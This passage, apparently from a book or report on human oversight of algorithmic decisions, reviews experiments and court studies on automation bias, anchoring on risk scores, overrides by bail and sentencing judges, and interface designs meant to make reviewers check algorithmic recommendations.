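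| Participants | System | Ideal contribution | Measured contribution | Participants' own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The less accurate participants should have left nearly everything to the accurate system, but they contributed almost four times as much as the ideal, which made the results worse. Douer and Meyer measured the results by sensitivity, the distance in standard deviations between the average good item and the average defective one, as they appear to the person or system. The system's sensitivity was 2.3 and the participants' was 1.0. Together they achieved 2.0, so the participants would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light.

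They gave the light too little weight. A participant who uses the light well will reject fairly short items when it is red and accept fairly long ones when it is green. For this group, the best distance between the red and green cutoffs was 3.9 standard deviations, but they averaged 2.0. Douer and Meyer attribute this to people overestimating their own ability compared with the system's. The participants had still noticed that the systems differed. They rated the accurate one 5.4 out of 7 for its ability to tell the items apart, and the other one 3.9.

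Participants' ratings of their own contribution ranked the four combinations in the same order as the measured contributions. Across the six group averages from this experiment and a second one, the correlation between rated and measured contribution was 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. The result supports this for comparisons between systems, since participants could tell when they had contributed more. But a rating of 2.5 out of 7 can't be translated into a percentage, and Douer and Meyer had to put the two measures on a common scale before comparing them. The ratings therefore don't show whether the group that contributed 46 per cent would have estimated its share at 46, 20 or 70 per cent.

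The ratings also depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the participant had contributed. Participants appear to have reasoned that a good system must have left them less to do. This reasoning works if people can judge the system's quality fairly well, as these participants could because they learned the right answer every time. A caseworker who rarely finds out whether a refused claimant was honest has much less evidence of how good the system is.

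Douer and Meyer's second experiment shows how a threshold can distort such impressions. Thirty students, all doing the harder version of the task, used two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart but had different thresholds. The first system had the same threshold as in the first experiment, and with it the students contributed 43 per cent, again far above the ideal 12. The second flagged 80 per cent of all items so that it would miss almost no defects. About half of its red lights were wrong, but its green lights were right 99 per cent of the time. The students rated its ability at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the first system, and contributed 85 per cent when the ideal was 73. They treated its red lights almost as they should have, but kept second-guessing its green ones. A benefits office that lowers its threshold to catch more fraud could lose its reviewers'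 confidence in the same way, even when the algorithm is right to clear a claim.

These experiments have little in common with decisions about people, except that a person gets a warning and makes a choice. The only thing to know about a rectangle is its length. The participants should have left the decision to the system, but it does not follow that a judge or doctor who has other relevant information should do the same.

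### Predicting when a system will fail

A reviewer who wants to intervene only when the algorithm is wrong has to recognise those cases in advance. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, studied this ability with a computer game in which the player must land a spaceship between two flags on the moon. After playing 30 rounds themselves, 119 students watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI system and 20 by a human. Each recording stopped after half to three quarters of the flight, and the students predicted whether the landing would succeed. They could earn money for correct predictions but did not learn whether they were right.

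The AI and the human succeeded equally often, but they flew differently. The human tended to steady the ship above the centre and then descend. The AI often flew outside the flags and slid the ship along the ground to the space between them. Students who knew which pilot they were watching correctly predicted 70 per cent of the human's successes and 66 per cent of the human's failures. They correctly predicted 62 per cent of the AI's successes and 54 per cent of its failures. The gap was similar for students who did not know who was flying, which suggests that the AI's unfamiliar style of flight caused it, not the label "AI".

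Six in ten of the landings succeeded, so the students who knew the pilot were right about the AI roughly 59 per cent of the time overall. They would have scored 60 per cent by predicting success every time, though that strategy would be useless for oversight because it would never identify a failure. The students correctly predicted 54 per cent of the AI's failures, which is only a little better than tossing a coin.

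The students did not notice that the AI was harder to predict and believed they had been right about equally often for both pilots. Their estimates were close to the truth for the AI and slightly too low for the human, so they weren't overconfident on average. But students who were better at the game were more confident without predicting any better. For every 10 percentage points by which their own success rate was higher, they believed they had predicted about 2 percentage points more of the landings correctly. If this applied to other work, an institution that chose its best caseworkers as reviewers would get people who were more confident about spotting the algorithm's mistakes but no better at it.

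The result from the spaceship game may not apply to decisions about people. Landing a spaceship resembles those decisions less than any of the forecasting tasks do, and the students had known the game for less than an hour. An experienced caseworker may have learned which kinds of claim the algorithm gets wrong. But the system in the game, like those that produce risk scores, reaches its results differently from a person, so a person's sense of what looks normal is a poor guide to whether it will succeed.

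The students in Tel Aviv seem to have judged themselves accurately and those in Zurich inaccurately, but the two groups were judging different things. In the benefits office described earlier, reviewers who clear 530 of 1,000 flagged claims know that they changed the result 530 times, which is the kind of influence Douer and Meyer's participants sensed. The reviewers don't know whether they helped, because they don't know that 30 of the claims they cleared were fraudulent or that 300 of the people they refused were honest. If an auditor gave them those totals, they would know how well they had done, but they still could not tell which of the next day's flags would be wrong.

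It is difficult to know whether one's influence helps, even with constant feedback. Douer and Meyer's less accurate participants saw both the light and the right answer on every trial, so they could have compared their own record with the system's. But with balanced errors, a person with a sensitivity of 2.0 instead of 2.3 classifies about 84 per cent of items correctly instead of 87, a difference of fewer than two items over 50 trials. A reviewer with a few dozen cases a month and no reliable outcomes would have almost no chance of noticing a loss of that size.

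### Reported and measured reliance

Reviewers can sense their influence to some extent. Asking them how much they rely on an algorithm seems to give an institution some information, but not enough to replace measurement, according to studies from 2026 that compare such reports with behaviour.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the reports accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, about 64 of every 100 people who report above-average reliance do rely on the system more than average, compared with 50 if the reports were unrelated to actual reliance. The reports accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in how often participants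 used the system's explanations.

People may also follow a system that they recognise is bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments with assistants instructed to make false claims. Participants who received feedback rated one unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61 per cent of the final trials. Without feedback, participants' reliance did not reflect the assistant's quality at all, although their ratings did to some extent. The paper attributes the gap to the difference between trust, an attitude, and reliance, a behaviour. A survey could therefore find that reviewers are sceptical of an algorithm even though they approve most of its recommendations.

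People can also make the opposite mistake and think reviewers are more independent than they are. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of the same advice when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label didn't affect how much they relied on the advice or how accurate they were. A hospital that went by their opinions would have concluded that the label made them more independent. This evidence deserves more weight than the experiments with false assistants because radiologists make consequential decisions about people and the study tested them on advice about their own kind of work.

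Even if reviewers accurately reported how often they relied on the system, their reports, like the override rate, would not show whether they relied on it in the right cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. If a manager asked the reviewers in the invented benefits office how often they followed the flags, they would truthfully answer "about half the time", which would not reveal that they make both errors.

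## Why reviewers follow a score they could reject

A reviewer with the power to reject a wrong score may follow it anyway. She may start from the score and adjust too little, look less hard for other evidence, or have stopped checking because the scores are usually right. A change to the screen that corrects one of these habits may not correct the others.

### Anchoring on the score

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who described it in 1974, studied people making estimates under uncertainty. Researchers who study advice use a related measure, the weight of advice:

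Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a claim is fraudulent, sees a score of 70 per cent and settles on 45. She has moved 25 of the 50 points towards the score, so its weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice an average weight of only about 0.3. It notes that a weight of 0.5 is generally reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of the person's own estimate. A risk score is rarely independent of the reviewer's estimate, because both are usually based on many of the same facts.

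In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) measured how much weight people gave a risk score in an online experiment with 554 members of the public. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each one's chance of missing a court date or being arrested before trial if released. One group also saw an algorithm's estimate. Green and Chen compared the two groups' answers about the same defendants and calculated an average weight of 0.61, which means that participants who saw the score relied on it more than on their own judgement.

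The participants should have relied on the score even more. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy was 0.756 for people without the score, 0.786 for people with it, and 0.807 for the score alone. Giving the score a high weight is therefore a mistake only when the reviewer has better information than the algorithm, and these participants had almost no such information.

The weight also varied with the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its weight was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When it was lower, the weight was about 0.6 for both. Participants went above the score in 30 per cent of their predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22 per cent for white defendants. Green and Chen attribute this second difference partly to participants raising their estimates for people with many previous arrests and convictions, which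 the algorithm had already taken into account. A caseworker who adjusts a score without knowing what went into it could easily count the same facts twice.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she refuses a flagged claim although the payslips in the file explain the discrepancy. A caseworker makes an error of omission if he pays a claim with an obviously forged document because the system did not flag the claim. The 100 missed frauds in the invented benefits office are not errors of omission by its reviewers, because they never see those claims.

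People can make both errors by searching less for other evidence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) proposes that people rarely analyse each recommendation, and instead decide when to follow the system based on a general view of how competent it is. This saves effort and works well while the system is right, but a reviewer may not read enough of the file to notice when it is wrong.

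Rosbach and colleagues counted errors of commission among 28 specialists, 25 of them qualified pathologists. The specialists first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue without help. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with the same images and an AI system's estimates on the screen. The percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one common test. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

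In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7 per cent, a specialist who had been right the first time followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold that determines what happens to the patient. In 29 others, the AI led a specialist from the wrong side to the right one. The specialists' average error still fell, from about 14 percentage points to 12. An AI system can therefore make estimates more accurate on average while causing slightly more errors than it corrects at that threshold.

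The 7 per cent figure may be too low or too high as a measure of automation bias. It is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the specialist had first been right and the AI wrong in 140 estimates, the 38 changes would be 27 per cent of those. But some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. The specialists never made a second estimate without it, so we cannot separate its influence from the normal variation between one person's repeated estimates. Earlier medical studies found similar rates, of 6 to 11 per cent, according to a review that Rosbach and colleagues cite.

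For half the images, the specialists had only ten seconds. They made 19 errors of commission with the time limit and 19 without it. Those made under the limit were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 for the others, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that the specialists relied more on the AI when they were short of time. Their average reliance over all the images, measured on a scale similar to the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A countdown is an imperfect substitute for the pressure of a heavy caseload.

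More experienced specialists relied on the AI less, although only two of the 28 had under five years' experience. Those who felt more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in an aided diagnosis could mislead a hospital that took it as a sign of independent checking.

### The control problem

Complacency develops more slowly than anchoring. After a long run of correct outputs, people assume the next one will be correct too and stop checking. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found this in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants. Experts are about as prone to it as beginners, and training does little to prevent it. Adding a second person may not help, because people who share a task tend to put in less effort.

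Some philosophers treat complacency as part of a wider "control problem", in which people who supervise a reliable automated system become too dependent on it or too hesitant to challenge it. The best-known statement of this problem is *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She pointed out that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to judge whether the machine is doing it properly. That person may be unable to follow the machine's calculations, and even a motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display that rarely changes. The skills needed to take over also fade without practice.

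According to this account, the problem gets worse as a system becomes more reliable, because people who rarely see errors have little reason to look for them. It stops mattering only when the system is so dependable that nobody needs to supervise it, as with an automatic gearbox. The most dangerous systems are therefore nearly always right. Poor systems are safer in this respect because they keep people alert. The account gives scores that predict reoffending as a leading example of tools that may be poor enough to do this.

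One remedy is to divide the work so that nobody has to check the software's decisions. In 2018 New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after injuries, was planning software that could accept simple claims, such as one for stitches in a cut, but could not refuse any. Staff would decide the remaining claims themselves, so no claimant would be refused money without a person considering the claim.

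The claim about reliability is more plausible about the reviewer's control than about the results. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases and its reviewer catches half the errors, leaving 10. If a better system is wrong in 2 cases, the reviewer may become complacent and catch neither. She would then have no actual control, but 2 people would receive a wrong decision instead of 10. Those two would still be worse off than with an alert reviewer, especially if their cases are unusual ones that a person would have recognised.

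Experiments on scores and warnings give mixed support to the claim that people rely more on more accurate systems. Douer and Meyer's factory inspectors did leave more of the decision to the more accurate of two warning systems. But participants in Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* gave a weight of 0.61 to a mediocre score. Given one defendant who would break the terms of release and one who would not, the algorithm rated the first as riskier about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The paper describes this accuracy as comparable to that of the tools American courts use. Evidently a system can strongly influence people without being highly reliable, so a court cannot assume that its judges will stay alert when a score is weak.

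*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a larger experiment that Green and Chen published later in 2019, tested whether people relied more on a score when it was more accurate. It used a bail task and a loan task, each with five ways of presenting the score. Participants relied more on the better predictions in only one of the ten combinations. They relied less on the better predictions in three, and there was no clear relationship in the other six. Some of this failure was unavoidable, because the accuracy of a single prediction depends partly on luck. If the algorithm gives a defendant a 30 per cent risk and the police later arrest him, the prediction looks poor, even if it was the best anyone could have made.

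None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how reviewers behave after months of reliable scores. The evidence on that comes mainly from people who watch machines for rare failures, whereas a judge or caseworker decides every case. Judges and caseworkers may become less vigilant in the same way, but it would take a long field study to establish this.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that evidence of automation bias in work done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The report covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots, so it supports the claim that the bias exists but cannot show how strong it is among people who use risk scores. It mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. It also warns that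 how well remedies work depends on the task and the users, who may resist having to do work they had chosen to delegate.

### When a score changes the aim

A score may change how much people care about the outcome it predicts, as well as how accurately they estimate its likelihood. A judge deciding on bail has to weigh the risk of a missed court date or a new crime against the defendant's liberty and the harm of jail. If seeing a risk score makes the judge give more weight to risk, the court has in effect adopted a stricter policy without anyone deciding on it.

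A judge who detains more people after seeing scores may have become more cautious or may simply think the defendants are more dangerous, and it is difficult to tell which. Asking judges for their risk estimates would not settle the matter, since the question itself might make them think more about risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 2,140 members of the public either to estimate risk or to make decisions, and either to see a score or not. The score was a percentage, with no recommendation. They used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for what the people making decisions believed, so that they could compare decisions with and without a score at the same level of believed risk.

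Half the participants dealt with bail. When they believed a defendant's risk was 30 per cent, seeing the score made them about 6 percentage points less likely to detain the defendant. When they believed it was 60 per cent, seeing the score made them about 9 points more likely to do so. The score had led them to give risk more weight. Simulations based on these results suggest that this change in weighting reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants but only 3.0 for Black defendants, widening the gap in detention rates from 5.6 points to 7.5.

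The other participants decided on applications for government home-improvement loans, which exist partly to help people on low incomes. Seeing the score lowered the average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. The rejection rate hardly changed, going from 22.1 to 23.1 per cent, although the lower estimates should have reduced it. When participants believed the risk was 30 per cent, they rejected 18.8 per cent of applicants if they had seen the score and 8.7 per cent if they had not. Green and Chen's simulations indicate that participants would have rejected about 15 per cent of applicants, rather than the actual 23 per cent, if the score had affected only their estimates of risk.

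Some of the apparent caution in the loan decisions may have been inattention. The people estimating risk earned a bonus for accuracy and the people making decisions did not, so the second group may have paid less attention to the score. If they had ignored it, rejections would have stayed the same, which is close to what happened. They cannot have ignored it completely, because their decisions about individual applicants partly followed the changes in estimated risk. This explanation is weaker for bail, where the score clearly changed the detention rate.

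Participants did not seem to notice any change in their priorities. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not, even though they had given risk more weight. An institution would also find the change hard to notice, because the score came with no recommendation. There were therefore no overrides to count, and each decision looked like a free exercise of judgement. If judges react similarly, a court that gives them scores could improve their predictions and leave them full formal authority, but still change the purpose their decisions serve. Green and Chen point to earlier research in which judges showed many of the same biases as the public, but they did not test judges.

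### Explanations and confidence displays

Explanations are meant to help reviewers see when the algorithm is wrong. In their larger 2019 experiment, Green and Chen gave some participants a list of the facts that had raised or lowered each score, partly so that they would not count those facts twice. The bail task had 1,156 participants and the loan task had 732, and each participant made 40 predictions. Those who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the score. People relied more on the better predictions only in the loan task with explanations, while those given explanations in the bail task relied more on the worse predictions.

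The pathologists also had explanations, in the form of a screen that marked the cells the AI had detected and showed examples to illustrate its reasoning, but they still moved towards its wrong answers. The study had no version without explanations, so we cannot tell from it whether the explanations helped at all. Buçinca and colleagues warn that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If so, an explanation would increase their reliance on the system whatever it contained.

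A confidence display shows the reviewer how confident the system is in its output. Buçinca and colleagues tested one in an experiment where 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and some participants also saw its percentage confidence when that confidence was low. Participants followed wrong suggestions more often with these simple displays than with designs that made them stop and think.

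A confidence display can warn a reviewer only about errors that the system can detect signs of. The image classifier that treated snow as evidence of a wolf could have been very confident that a husky in the snow was a wolf. A risk score is also already a probability, so a caseworker may find it hard to interpret a second percentage that expresses confidence in the first.

### Feedback on past outcomes

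Reviewers could plausibly learn when to trust a score if they found out what happened to the people they assessed. Green and Chen tested this by telling some participants the real outcome after every prediction. They measured how much each design closed the gap in accuracy between unaided people and the score.

| What participants saw | Gap closed, bail | Gap closed, loans |
|---|---|---|
| The score alone | 46% | 68% |
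| The score, then the real outcome | 1% | 33% |
| The score after making a first prediction | 60% | 82% |

Feedback made people less accurate, and in the bail task it removed almost all the benefit of having a score. The reason appears to be that outcomes are all or nothing. A defendant with a 30 per cent risk either returns to court or does not, and after seeing the first result many participants began to predict 0 or 100 per cent. In the bail task, the share of predictions that matched the score fell from 43 per cent for the first defendant to an average of 26 per cent for the rest.

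Such predictions lower a person's average score. On Green and Chen's scale, each prediction earns 1 minus the square of its error. Suppose ten defendants each have a 30 per cent risk of missing court, and three of them do. Someone who predicts 30 per cent for all ten earns an average of 0.79. Someone who predicts 0 per cent for everyone is exactly right about seven defendants but averages only 0.70, because the errors on the other three are so large.

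Showing reviewers totals might avoid this, but the experiment did not test it. Reviewers could be told, for example, that 31 of the last 100 people with a score of 30 per cent missed court. A real court would also have to wait weeks or months for outcomes, and would have none for the people it detained.

### Deciding before seeing the score

If people anchor on the first number they see, an institution can ask them to form their own view before showing them the score. In Green and Chen's experiment, this design was the most accurate and came closest to equal treatment by race. When participants were simply shown the score, their departures from it were on average 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Forming their own view first reduced this difference to 0.6 points.

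The gain in accuracy was small, about the same as showing people a plain score from an algorithm roughly 1 per cent more accurate. Unexpectedly, most of it was already present in participants' first predictions, made before they saw the score for that person. In the bail task, these predictions earned 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw scores, and seeing the score raised the figure to 0.782. Green and Chen conclude that seeing scores for earlier cases had trained participants to predict better.

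Learning to predict from an algorithm's scores is good for a reviewer's accuracy but less good for her independence. She may also learn the algorithm's mistakes, which would make her first opinion a weaker check on it. Participants who decided before seeing the score were no better than the others at relying on it when it was accurate. In both tasks, participants who saw less accurate scores tended to rate the algorithm as more accurate.

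In their experiment with meals, Buçinca and colleagues compared three ways to make people think before accepting advice. Some participants chose first and could then revise their choice, some had to click a button to see the suggestion, and some waited 30 seconds for it. Together, these designs significantly reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with the explanation and confidence displays, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone.

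The designs also have drawbacks. In the invented benefits office, a 30-second wait on each of the 1,000 flagged claims would add more than eight hours of work. Deciding before seeing the score takes even longer, because the reviewer has to study every file as if there were no algorithm. An office that bought the algorithm to save time would lose much of that saving. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. If reviewers also dislike having to decide first, they may enter a careless answer just to see the score, and that answer would be wrongly recorded as an independent judgement. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work the most, so an office might see the least improvement in the reviewers who were least inclined to check.

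## What happens when judges depart from risk scores

Most participants in the online bail experiments saw little besides the score and a short profile. Judges have legal experience and a file on the defendant, so they should be better able to recognise a wrong score. Studies of American courts have looked at whether scores change judges' decisions, whether overrides make those decisions more accurate, and whether overrides widen or narrow racial gaps. These are separate questions, because a judge who follows most scores might still choose her few overrides badly.

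### What a score tells a judge

Most courts calculate risk scores by adding up points. Staff give a defendant points for facts associated with reoffending in past cases, such as youth or earlier convictions, and the total determines a risk category or a recommendation.

Virginia introduced a score of this kind across the state in 2002 for sentencing people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. Its legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and the state's sentencing commission set the threshold so that about a quarter scored below it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the cover sheet that the judge receives. It gives the range of sentences in the state's guidelines, and below that is a box that a probation officer or prosecutor ticks if the offender's score is low. The tick recommends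 "diversion", which means probation or another lighter punishment. The sheet doesn't give the probability that the person will reoffend. A judge who goes outside the guidelines must write down a reason, but the judge can ignore the tick without explanation because both diversion and the usual sentence count as within the guidelines for a low-risk offender.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial, in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges receive a report that gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It also includes a recommendation to release or detain, and facts the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's address and signs of mental illness. Judges may override the recommendation for any reason.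 They usually decide from the report before the video hearing, which lasts less than five minutes, so what they know beyond the scores comes mostly from written information.

### Whether scores change decisions

Risk scores change judges' decisions, but usually by less than policymakers intended. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory for bail in 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020). More than half of this increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 as judges returned to their old habits.

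The number of people who got out of jail rose less than the number released without bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, whereas full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 37. Many of the people whom judges released without bail would presumably have paid it if required.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who scored just below the threshold with those just above it. The two groups are nearly identical except that only the first is recommended for diversion, so a sudden difference in their sentences is due to the recommendation. Offenders just below the threshold were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of low-scoring offenders.

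The legislature had hoped to send fewer nonviolent offenders to jail or prison, but the overall rate did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found this by comparing eligible offenders before and after 2002 with offenders who never received a score. Judges had become more lenient with people whose box was ticked and harsher with those whose box was not, apparently treating an empty box as a warning. The tick also influenced judges less over time. They diverted 45 to 50 per cent of low-risk offenders in the early years and 35 to 40 per cent by the later ones. In a survey of the state's judges, only half said that they always or almost always considered the score, and one likened using it to visiting a psychic.

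Prosecutors make some of these decisions as much as judges do. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, in which the two sides often agree on a sentence and the judge approves it. The prosecutor can see the score during the negotiations.

A recommendation can also influence a judge who learns nothing new from it. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025) that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that official advice makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can point to the advice if a released defendant commits a crime.

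Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders offers some support for this. A high score allows a longer sentence than the guidelines normally permit, while a low score changes nothing. Yet after the state adopted the score, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who would not have, and a low score gives them some protection. But this protection cannot be the whole explanation, because Stevenson and Doleac's *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* found that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply.

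Elections appear to affect judges in a similar way. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain shortly before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and released defendants missed court or were rearrested at nearly the same rate throughout. A court that saw its override rate fall in those weeks could easily mistake the judges' caution for greater trust in the algorithm.

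In the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seeing the Public Safety Assessment raised agreement with it by about 5.6 points. The trial involved only one judge, and Raji and Liu warn that this judge may have relied on the score less because it appeared in only half the cases.

### Whether overrides improve accuracy

A judge may override a recommendation because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she wants to release more people than the designers of the algorithm did. Only the first reason tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

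Effect of discretion = misconduct rate under the judge − misconduct rate under the algorithm

The misconduct rate is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested for a new crime. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 136 of them, or 17 per cent, commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the same number, but chosen the 800 with the lowest risk scores. If 112 of those, or 14 per cent, would have committed misconduct, the judge's discretion has raised the rate by 3 percentage points. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm's designers but agreed with its ranking would release the same 800 people as the algorithm, so the effect would be zero.

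To get round the selective labels problem, Angelova and colleagues use the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For all defendants below a given score, they plot the misconduct rate among those each judge released against the share that judge released. They then extend a straight line through the points to a release rate of 100 per cent, which gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone below that score were released. Repeating this for different scores gives estimates of the misconduct rate at different release rates if the algorithm decided whom to release.

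The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

| Defendants released | Share of all defendants | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judges released | 83% | 15.9% |
| Everyone (estimate) | 100% | 14.7% |
| Those the algorithm would release (estimate) | 84.5% | 13.8% |

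A judge who chose people by lottery would expect a misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent, however many she released. The people real judges released had a higher rate. After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm, and 69 per cent a higher rate than a lottery. On average, discretion added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. The version of the paper published in 2025 also reports the 90 per cent figure.

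The comparison with a lottery is less secure than the comparison with the algorithm, because the 69 per cent has a standard error of 14 points and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 97 per cent. Both figures also depend on extending the line. If the researchers had instead allowed for the possibility that the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the cautious assumption about everyone beyond that point, the share was still at least 87 per cent.

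Angelova and colleagues also observe that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate than it has now. More defendants would commit misconduct, however. Judges release 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 132 of those released commit misconduct. If the city released all 1,000, about 147 would.

In the Dane County trial, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the assessment alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, whether or not the judge saw it. The two results can both be right, because Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, whereas the Dane County analysis used the algorithm's recommendations unchanged. An algorithm may rank defendants well but have a threshold that is too strict, and a judge who corrects for this improves the decisions even if she is worse at ranking.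 The two places also used different algorithms, and the one judge in the Wisconsin trial may not be typical.

In Virginia, using the risk score in sentencing did not noticeably reduce reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that the share of nonviolent offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point, and other measures showed no robust decline. To test whether judges departed from the score because they knew more about risk, the researchers built a second predictive algorithm from the state's records. Its predictions did not help explain which recommendations judges rejected. Judges may have had information that was not in those records, but if so, it did not produce a detectable fall in reoffending.

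### What distinguished the better judges

About one judge in ten in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm, and not simply by luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for statistical noise. They could not reliably identify the better judges individually, so they compared a group likely to be more skilled with the rest. The first group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

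Skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and released similar shares of defendants at each score, so a court could not have identified its best judges from their override rates. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict skill either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group, but this was the only clear result among the eight characteristics the researchers tested, and one such result in eight tests may well be due to chance.

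The groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The skilled judges did better than the model of their own behaviour, so the other information they considered was helping them. The remaining judges did worse than the model of theirs. They were harsher towards defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither is a strong sign of risk, and more lenient when a pretrial officer had noted a real sign of danger.

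Less skilled judges also reacted more to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. When someone on pretrial release was arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime, less skilled judges who heard the case became stricter with other defendants. Their release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while skilled judges' rates did not fall. The judge hearing the violent case was usually not the one who had released the person. The extra detentions did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate.

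Skilled judges relied less on cash bail and more on other conditions. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones also gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. Angelova and colleagues interpret these differences as evidence that skilled judges use information better. But if supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of these judges may have been better at helping defendants than at predicting their behavior. A court that wanted to copy them would then need to pay for treatment as well as train its judges.

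### Whether overrides widen racial gaps

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges setting bail were more likely to reject a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black. In Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, Stevenson says judges treat "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

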